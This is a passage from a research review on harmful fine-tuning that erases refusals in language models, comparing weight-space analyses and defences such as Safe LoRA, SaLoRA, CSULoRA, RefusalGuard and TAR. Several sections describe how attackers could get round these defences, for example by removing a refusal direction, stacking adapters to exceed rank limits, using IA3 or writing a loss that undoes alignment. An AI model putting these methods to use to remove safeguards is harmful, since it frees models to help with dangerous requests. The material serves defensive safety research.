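Perin and colleagues also measured how later fine-tuning on mathematics affected these directions. The directions' share of the total change from the base model fell in every case, and the models where it fell most lost the most safety. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning left these directions intact and added a large change elsewhere. The correlation is therefore consistent with their view that fine-tuning counteracts the safety directions, but doesn't prove it.

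*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of safety from gradients. A gradient gives the change to each weight that would most quickly lower the loss on an example, here a harmful request followed by a refusal. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 86 to 95% of the squared size of the gradient. Applying only those 20 directions to a model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning restored its earlier level of safety, so Zhang and colleagues put the dimension below 20.

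Some of this concentration would appear for any short text. The gradient for a weight matrix is the sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a 30-token text can't produce a gradient of rank above 30. To show that safety is unusually low-dimensional, researchers would have to compare refusals with equally short examples of other behaviours.

### What an adapter's weights reveal about its training

The orientation of an adapter's directions might identify what it learned, even if their number indicates little about safety. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested this on 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

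| Group | How Paul made the adapters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Supervised fine-tuning on responses that people preferred | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO favouring the more harmful response | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO favouring the less helpful response | 6 |
| Refusal steering | Activation directions written into the weights without training | 6 |
| Sycophancy steering | The same method, for excessive agreement with the user | 4 |
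| Pilot | DPO adapters from an earlier experiment | 4 |

For each matrix, Paul measured the size of the change, its shape (including stable rank) and its direction relative to an average healthy adapter. Paul then used a simple classifier to tell the groups apart and reports its performance as AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of another. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

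The classifier, trained on 23 adapters and tested on 11, separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly. But every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning and none of the altered ones did, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method.

The comparison between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness avoids this problem, because both groups used DPO with the same settings. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. The AUC fell to 0.50 with the query matrices alone and to 0.83 with the value matrices alone, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00 for the latter. All the DPO runs shared a random seed, and each used 200 training examples. If all the runs in a group used the same examples, the classifier could have separated the groups by their examples instead of their objectives.

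The classifier gave the direction measurements about ten times as much weight as the shape measurements. In an earlier pilot with seven adapters, the summary statistics, including stable rank, were within 4% of the healthy average after 600 steps of harmful training, even though behaviour had diverged the most by then. Inspecting only the stable rank of such an adapter would therefore give little reason to suspect it.

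Paul then measured harmful compliance on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled, using Llama Guard to judge the responses. On average, the healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the requests, the inverted-helpfulness adapters with 15.3% and the inverted-harmlessness adapters with 26.6%. Across the 24 adapters in these groups, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance (1 would mean identical rankings).

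This correlation mostly reflects the gap between two clusters. Healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999. The DPO cluster included the inverted-helpfulness adapters, which were hardly more harmful than the healthy ones. Among the inverted-harmlessness adapters, the size of the change correlated almost perfectly with compliance. Paul calls that finding exploratory, and longer training would increase both the size of the change and compliance.

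After training on DPO adapters, the classifier failed completely on steering adapters, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). None of the steering adapters produced coherent text. Llama Guard marked 99.4% of their output unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 responses. The failure shows that a detector trained on one kind of adapter can be confidently wrong about another, but not how it would handle a working adapter from a different method.

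### The dispute over a safety subspace in the weights

Many defences are based on the assumption that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights, which a developer could protect during fine-tuning. *LSSF* describes such a subspace as stable under fine-tuning and separate from the model's general capabilities. Mou and colleagues, who argue for something similar, compared the main input directions of each safety update with those of the original weights. They found that the maximum similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and they reduced general ability more.

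This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison covered only the top eight directions of each matrix. A weight matrix usually has thousands of input directions that together span the whole space, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. An experiment by Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggests that safety updates make some use of the model's main directions. They removed the part of an adapter's change that overlapped with the top 64 directions of the original weights, which reduced safety until they scaled up the remainder.

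Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested the assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's base weights from its released chat weights and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the chat model on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two. They kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace and compared it with the part inside a random subspace of the same dimension.

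Harmful updates and mathematics updates both put about as much of their squared size in the candidate subspace as in a random one. If the candidate were specific to safety, harmful updates should fall inside it more than mathematics updates do. The candidate directions did have a stronger effect than random ones, and Ponkshe and colleagues report that they strengthened whatever the model was learning. The table shows results for the mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data with half of the directions kept. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5.

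| Model and measure | Before | Candidate half kept | Random half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 47% | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

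The results for the two smaller models fit the claim that the candidate directions amplify both abilities. The result for the largest model is less clear, because the candidate directions raised harmfulness by 0.12 more than random directions did but improved mathematics no more than random ones. Such a small difference could be noise, but a partly safety-specific subspace would also produce it.

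Ponkshe and colleagues also removed the candidate directions from the mixed update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster.

They then compared the main directions of the updates with each other, in case safety lay outside the candidate subspace. Harmful training and the original alignment affect safety in opposite ways, so if they shared a safety subspace, their directions should overlap most. But the update from mathematics training overlapped most with the harmful one. This could be partly because those two updates both began from the chat model, while the alignment update began from the base model.

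A developer's alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-tuned models by fine-tuning the base models on safe answers from BeaverTails. In these models, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update. But a base model also has to learn from this data how to answer questions, so the update may not isolate safety either. The researchers report the same findings for a model that they made safe with DPO, and found no single layer in which the two kinds of learning were separate.

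The results for activations and the evidence for a refusal direction can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Activations on mathematics prompts and on harmful prompts overlapped well above chance, sometimes more than activations on two harmful datasets did. But the measure compares the directions that account for most of the activations' size. Two sets of prompts could share all of those directions and still differ consistently along one that accounts for less of it. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is a difference of that kind.

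The disagreement over weights may have a similar explanation. In Llama 2-Chat, Wei and colleagues could remove refusals with little loss of general ability only after excluding the parts of the weights that both relied on. The strongest directions of an alignment update can therefore relate mostly to general ability, while a smaller part that is more specific to refusing lies among them or elsewhere.

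Isolating that part may require describing the weights differently. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* proves that, if activations are mixtures of many sparse concepts, a search for safety directions in the original activations has an error that cannot be eliminated. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rotated the weights of a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B into coordinates based on its activations for refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average attack score of 53.8 (lower is safer). Freezing the 10% of original weights most relevant to safety reduced the score to 34.0, and freezing 10% of the rotated coordinates reduced it to 14.7. Coordinates built from ordinary text would be a useful control, because freezing any set of influential coordinates might limit how far fine-tuning can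 change the model.

### How to tell a safety subspace from a sensitive one

Some directions in the weights affect almost everything a model does, so changing them will reduce refusals but also accuracy in mathematics and perhaps the ability to write sentences. Ponkshe and colleagues set two requirements for a real safety subspace. Updates that strengthen or weaken safety should lie mostly inside it. Updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, and any overlap should leave safety unchanged.

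*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers one way to find candidate directions in weight space. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions on a given kind of data. The directions with the largest effect on a skill form that skill's sensitivity subspace. The subspace for refusals will also include directions that matter for all skills, so researchers would need to compute the subspaces for several other skills to see which directions appear only for refusals.

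Researchers would then have to test the candidate by intervention. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of mathematics problems correctly. Researchers derive one set of directions from refusals, a second from mathematics by the same method, and a third at random, then remove each in turn. These invented results show what the two explanations predict.

| Directions removed | If the refusal set is safety-specific | If it is generally sensitive |
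|---|---|---|
| From refusals | 10% refusals, 68% mathematics | 10% refusals, 30% mathematics |
| From mathematics | 93% refusals, 25% mathematics | 20% refusals, 25% mathematics |
| Random | 94% refusals, 69% mathematics | 94% refusals, 69% mathematics |

The refusal rate after removing the first set is 10% under both explanations, so it cannot distinguish them. A comparison with directions derived from another skill would. Random directions are not an adequate control, because both kinds of subspace have a larger effect than random directions do.

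The weight changes being compared should also be equal in size, because a larger edit could look more specific than it is. The test requests and the wording of the refusals should differ from those used to find the directions, because a subspace might capture only a stock phrase. A narrow, harmless habit, such as always answering in French, would be a fairer control than mathematics. If researchers could isolate a French subspace just as easily, safety would have no special status in the weights.

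Wei and colleagues came closest to this test, but they compared refusals only with general ability. Mou and colleagues included finance and code but did not remove anything. Passing the test would show which weights produce a model's current refusals, but fine-tuning might still remove those refusals through other weights, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze the layers their analysis had identified.

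## Defences that rely on the form of the update

Some defences restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights, so that an update cannot change whatever produces refusals. These defences only work if someone can enforce the restriction. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can do this by fixing the adapter's rank, choosing the target modules and altering the trained update before anyone uses the model. A developer that releases open weights controls none of this and can only change the model itself before release.

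Limiting the rank of an update gives a fine-tuning service little protection, since low-rank adapters remove most refusals. Freezing layers preserved refusals only against small amounts of harmful data. Most recent proposals therefore limit the directions in which an update can change the model, although researchers still dispute whether safety has distinct directions in the weights.

### Safe LoRA

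*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting an adapter after training, using only the weights of the base and chat versions of the model. The method treats each adapted matrix separately, in four steps.

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights: V = W_chat − W_base.
2. Build a matrix that projects onto the output directions V uses: P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by P, and measure the cosine similarity between PΔW and ΔW.
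4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Suppose V's outputs lie only along the first of two coordinates, and the update is the column (1, 4). Its projection is (1, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 1/√17, or about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.35, the method would replace the update with its projection. An update of (4, 1) has a similarity of 0.97 and would stay unchanged. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that the updates that damage safety are those pointing away from the alignment change.

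The adapted matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and if V is square and invertible, P is the identity matrix and the projection leaves the update unchanged. The projection can restrict an update only if the columns of V do not span the whole output space.

Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C is not a true projection, because it multiplies the part of the update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction. These factors add up to ‖V‖. If ‖V‖ were 10, the average factor over 4,096 directions would be about 0.002, so the correction could nearly delete the update.

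The table gives attack success rates, measured by phrase matching on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, for models fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. The task score is MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, except in the dialogue rows, where it measures how much the model's summaries overlap with reference summaries.

| Model and training data | Attack success before | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA | Task score before | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
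|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 34% | 51% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 29% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

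After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues corrected every adapted matrix, and both models returned almost exactly to their original scores. Deleting the adapter would also have restored those scores. The dialogue results are better evidence for the method, because the corrected models kept nearly all of what they had learned about summarising. In those tests, Hsu and colleagues corrected about 11% of the adapted matrices in Llama 2, selected by a threshold, and about 35% in Llama 3.

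Adding safety examples to the training set, equal to 10% of the number of harmful ones, is a simpler defence that did about as well on the dialogue data. Attack success rates were 10.3% for Llama 2 and 8.5% for Llama 3. The defence failed on the much larger Alpaca dataset, where the rate was still 80%.

The correction also works on full fine-tuning, because it applies to any change to a weight matrix. After full fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate against Llama 2 was 95.5%, almost the same as after LoRA, and the correction again reduced it to 3.0%.

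The check doesn't distinguish updates that move with the alignment change from those that move against it. An update of −V would turn the chat model back into the base model, yet it lies entirely inside the permitted directions and has a similarity of 1 under the exact projection. A rank-8 adapter can't reproduce all of −V, but Perin and colleagues found that six directions per matrix accounted for nearly all the refusals that their own safety training had added to Llama 2 7B. Someone who controls only the training data would struggle to produce such an update, but a customer who can also write the loss function, as Tinker allows, could push training towards it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find a way round it.

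### SaLoRA

Safe LoRA needs the base weights, which developers do not always release. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, instead collected about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and recorded what each adapted matrix produced on them. They took the 32 strongest directions in those outputs as the columns of a matrix U, and placed a fixed matrix after the adapter:

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA

The adapter then cannot write along those 32 directions, however long training lasts. Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update inside its chosen subspace, while SaLoRA removes the part inside its own. The two rules are compatible because Safe LoRA derives its subspace from a change in weights and SaLoRA from activations, but they show little agreement on where a safe update should lie.

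The fixed matrix makes training harder. Li and colleagues compensated by initialising the adapter with directions relevant to the task. Without that step, SaLoRA did worse on commonsense reasoning than ordinary LoRA.

Four models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, and Llama Guard 3 judged their answers to harmful prompts from AdvBench. From the third column on, each cell gives the share of unsafe answers at rank 16 and then at rank 32.

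| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | 15.7%, 14.5% | 3.5%, 4.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | 10.1%, 9.4% | 2.9%, 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 8.5%, 6.7% | 2.9%, 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | 63.0%, 66.7% | 31.7%, 36.5% |

With ordinary LoRA, doubling the rank made one model less safe and three models safer, so a service that lowered its rank limit from 32 to 16 would not have reliably improved safety.

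SaLoRA did not reduce task performance either. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% accuracy with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. The share of unsafe answers was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. At rank 64, accuracy was 65.7% with SaLoRA and 62.8% with LoRA.

The safety test favours SaLoRA because SaLoRA's 32 directions came from 70% of the AdvBench prompts, the test used the other 30%, and AdvBench is highly repetitive. These experiments also used only benign training data.

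### CSULoRA

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) returned to the difference between chat and base weights in *CSULoRA*, with two changes. They kept only enough of V's strongest directions to account for 95% of its squared size, which avoids the identity-matrix problem when those directions do not fill the whole space. They looked at V's input directions as well as its output directions.

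The method then splits every update into four parts, depending on whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither lie in V's main directions. It keeps the part where both do and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is that part's squared size divided by the sum of the kept part's squared size and 5% of the total squared size. Suppose the squared sizes are 5 for the kept part, 15 for each of the two mixed parts and 65 for the part where neither lies in those directions. The divisor is 5 + 5 = 10. The mixed parts have λ = 1.5 and shrink to 40% of their size, and the last part has λ = 6.5 and shrinks to 13%. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

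To test it, they trained rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices with 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe. They measured attack success by phrase matching on AdvBench and task performance with IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attack success | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Gemma 3 4B, attack success | Gemma 3 4B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
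| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma and failed completely on Llama, while SaLoRA gave little protection on either model. CSULoRA worked on both, but on Llama it lost about 40% of the IFEval gain from fine-tuning.

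Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. For example, they set Safe LoRA's threshold to 0.5 because they found that 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues had used on Llama 2, changed almost nothing in their models. They also note that their subspace is only a stand-in for safety and may include other things the model learned.

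### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, moved the restriction from weights to activations. Their method leaves every weight frozen and trains small low-rank edits to the activations at chosen layers. Before training, they find a cone of refusal directions in each of those layers, similar to the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues studied. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (size of the edit inside the refusal subspace)²

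so the edits can still enter the subspace, at a cost. A service that adopted this would have to offer edits to activations in place of LoRA.

In tests of RefusalGuard, five models were trained on ten harmful examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on three benchmarks was 69 to 75% after ordinary LoRA and 0.9 to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. The RefusalGuard model scored 6.5 to 9 points lower than the LoRA model on three ordinary tasks. After benign training on mathematics, attacks succeeded 34 to 39% of the time with LoRA and 3.5 to 5.0% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard.

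The low attack success rates probably overstate the protection. On AdvBench, the Llama model trained with RefusalGuard had an attack success rate below 1%, yet 21% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness score, compared with 67% for LoRA. The attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100% in this experiment, which suggests that the attack success rate counts answers that aren't refusals, whether or not they are harmful.

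Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of editing activations. A separate series of runs on Llama 3.1 8B edited activations with and without the penalty. Over 1,000 steps, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41% without the penalty and to 12% with it. The penalty lowered task performance by about one point.

### Testing the defences under the same conditions

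Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the tests of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA differ in the layers adapted, the rank, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the harmful questions and the judge. Hsu and colleagues used rank 8 and trained Llama 2 for five passes. Li and colleagues used ranks from 16 to 64, a learning rate four times as high, and one pass over Alpaca. These differences may explain why Safe LoRA cut Llama 2's attack success rate on Alpaca from 86.7% to 6.7% in one paper, but unsafe answers only from 23.7% to 15.7% in the other.

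Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose settings the way ordinary users do, by looking for the best task performance. They fine-tuned four models on benign tasks with checkable answers. They tried ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on either the query and value matrices or every linear layer, and kept the most accurate result for each method. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to 1,840 harmful questions.

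| Model and task | Accuracy before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Unsafe answers before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 45.9% | 68.5% | 67.8% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 48.1% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 57.7% | 72.8% | 79.1% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 23.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

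Safe LoRA improved both measures for Qwen3 4B and made both worse in the two science rows. A defence has little to fix when a customer trains carefully on harmless data, and ordinary LoRA did little harm here. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time before LoRA and 3.6 to 7.8% of the time after it, across all four tasks.

Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes over the training data and then recovered, so an experiment that stops after one pass may measure the model near its least safe point. Some tasks also made the safety measurement unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those answers as unsafe. Safe LoRA appeared to help greatly in such cases, partly because it kept the models able to write sentences.

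Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test SaLoRA, CSULoRA or RefusalGuard, and they used only benign data. Nobody has yet compared the four defences on the same harmful data with settings tuned separately for each.

### Training against simulated attacks

For open weights, the developer has to make the released model itself hard to fine-tune. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this with TAR, a method that repeatedly attacks the model during safety training. They assume an attacker who can change any weight but has only enough computing power for about 500 training steps.

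At each round, the method copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then changes the original model to minimise

λ₁ × (safety loss after the attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary abilities before the attack)

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of the attack would take a great deal of computation, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

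The choice of safety loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, that loss became very high for the first few steps, but then the attacker recovered. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked for all 64 steps. That experiment concerned hazardous knowledge. For refusals, they used a DPO loss.

The main experiments aimed to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama 3 8B, measured by multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. They included up to 26 attacks with different lengths, learning rates and datasets, some using full fine-tuning and others PEFT.

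| Subject | Accuracy, no defence | Lowest after attacks, other defences | After attacks, TAR | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted attacks far better than the alternatives, but the model lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy on other subjects. Its resistance to PEFT attacks and to some learning rates was uneven. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute this to the attacks they simulated during training, and suggest that developers could patch such gaps one at a time.

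The weakness against PEFT matters because every adapter update is also a possible full update. A safeguard that blocked all full updates of a given size would therefore block adapter updates of that size too. But a safeguard that withstands a set of full fine-tuning runs has only blocked the paths those runs took. Adapter training follows a different path, so a defence built against one kind of attack can fail against the other.

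The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3, and some defended models in TamperBench showed similar losses. Refusals may be harder to protect than knowledge because the attacker needs to teach the model so little. A May 2026 study found that attackers could still break safeguards of this kind.

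### Several independent refusal routes

Removing one activation direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing, so another approach is to train the model to have spare refusal directions. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, take the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. A model is said to fail open if it complies as soon as it loses one direction.

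The method runs for ten rounds. In each round, it finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model and adds it to a list. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests while blocking every direction on the list, at all layers, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. A second loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1 to 11.1% for four other training-based defences. The difference from the best of these was not statistically significant. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered fell from 98% to 92%.

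Coalson and Hong then removed all ten listed directions from Llama 3 8B at once, and only 1% of attacks succeeded. When they repeated the training but blocked only the newest direction in each round, 97% succeeded after all ten were removed. Blocking the whole list therefore made the routes independent. The number of routes is less clear. Only the first five directions became noticeably active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't describe.

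When the defence was trained with rank-128 adapters on every linear layer, about 5% of the parameters, attack success and general accuracy on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning, and the models answered more harmless requests. Low-rank updates can therefore build several refusal routes as well as remove one. If a developer released such a defence as a separate adapter file, anyone could delete the file. Merging the adapter into the weights would avoid that, but anyone who had the earlier weights could still use them.

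The main experiments cover jailbreak prompts and the removal of directions, but not harmful fine-tuning. Removing a direction amounts to a rank-1 edit of the weights, so the model did resist one very restricted kind of weight change. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing in whatever way works, and does not have to disable the routes one at a time.

### A guarantee up to a certain rank

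Under the guarantee that Lermen and colleagues suggested, no set of updates with rank at most r in each matrix could bring the refusal rate below a chosen level while leaving the model useful. None of the defences described here offers this. They have been tested only against particular attacks, and there are far too many possible updates of a given rank to test them all.

Even a guarantee at rank 1 would be hard to achieve, because it would have to rule out the rank-1 edit by Arditi and colleagues and specify which matrices the attacker may adapt.

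If a defence is guaranteed only against adapters up to a certain rank, an attacker with the weights could choose a higher rank at little cost. Rank-8 adapters on Llama 3 70B have about 22 million parameters, so rank-1,024 adapters would have about 2.8 billion. At 12 bytes for each trained parameter, they would need about 34 GB of memory, plus about 35 GB for the frozen weights in 4 bits. Both would fit on one 80 GB GPU, with about 11 GB left for everything else. The guarantee would have to cover ranks up to about 1,000 before it forced an attacker to rent a second GPU for this model.

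Attackers could also build up rank in stages, each of which respects the limit. The rank of the sum of two updates can be as high as the sum of their ranks, so someone who merges a rank-8 adapter into the model and trains another can reach rank 16, and ten rounds can reach rank 80.

Other changes need few parameters but can have a high rank. IA3 rescales a matrix's outputs, which changes the matrix from W to DW, where D is a diagonal matrix. For a square matrix of width 4,096, this takes 4,096 parameters, half as many as a rank-1 adapter, but the change (D − I)W can have full rank. A limit on rank would not stop someone from training IA3 on harmful data. Deleting scattered weights, as Wei and colleagues did, can also produce a high-rank change. The guarantee would not cover full fine-tuning or jailbreak prompts either.

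A fine-tuning service could enforce the limit, provided it measured rank against the original model rather than the customer's last version, so that customers could not get round the limit by training longer in stages. It could also refuse to offer IA3 or full fine-tuning. For open weights, a guarantee would be useful mainly for very large models, where full fine-tuning needs many GPUs. The guarantee would make an attack more expensive only if it covered every rank an attacker could afford to train.
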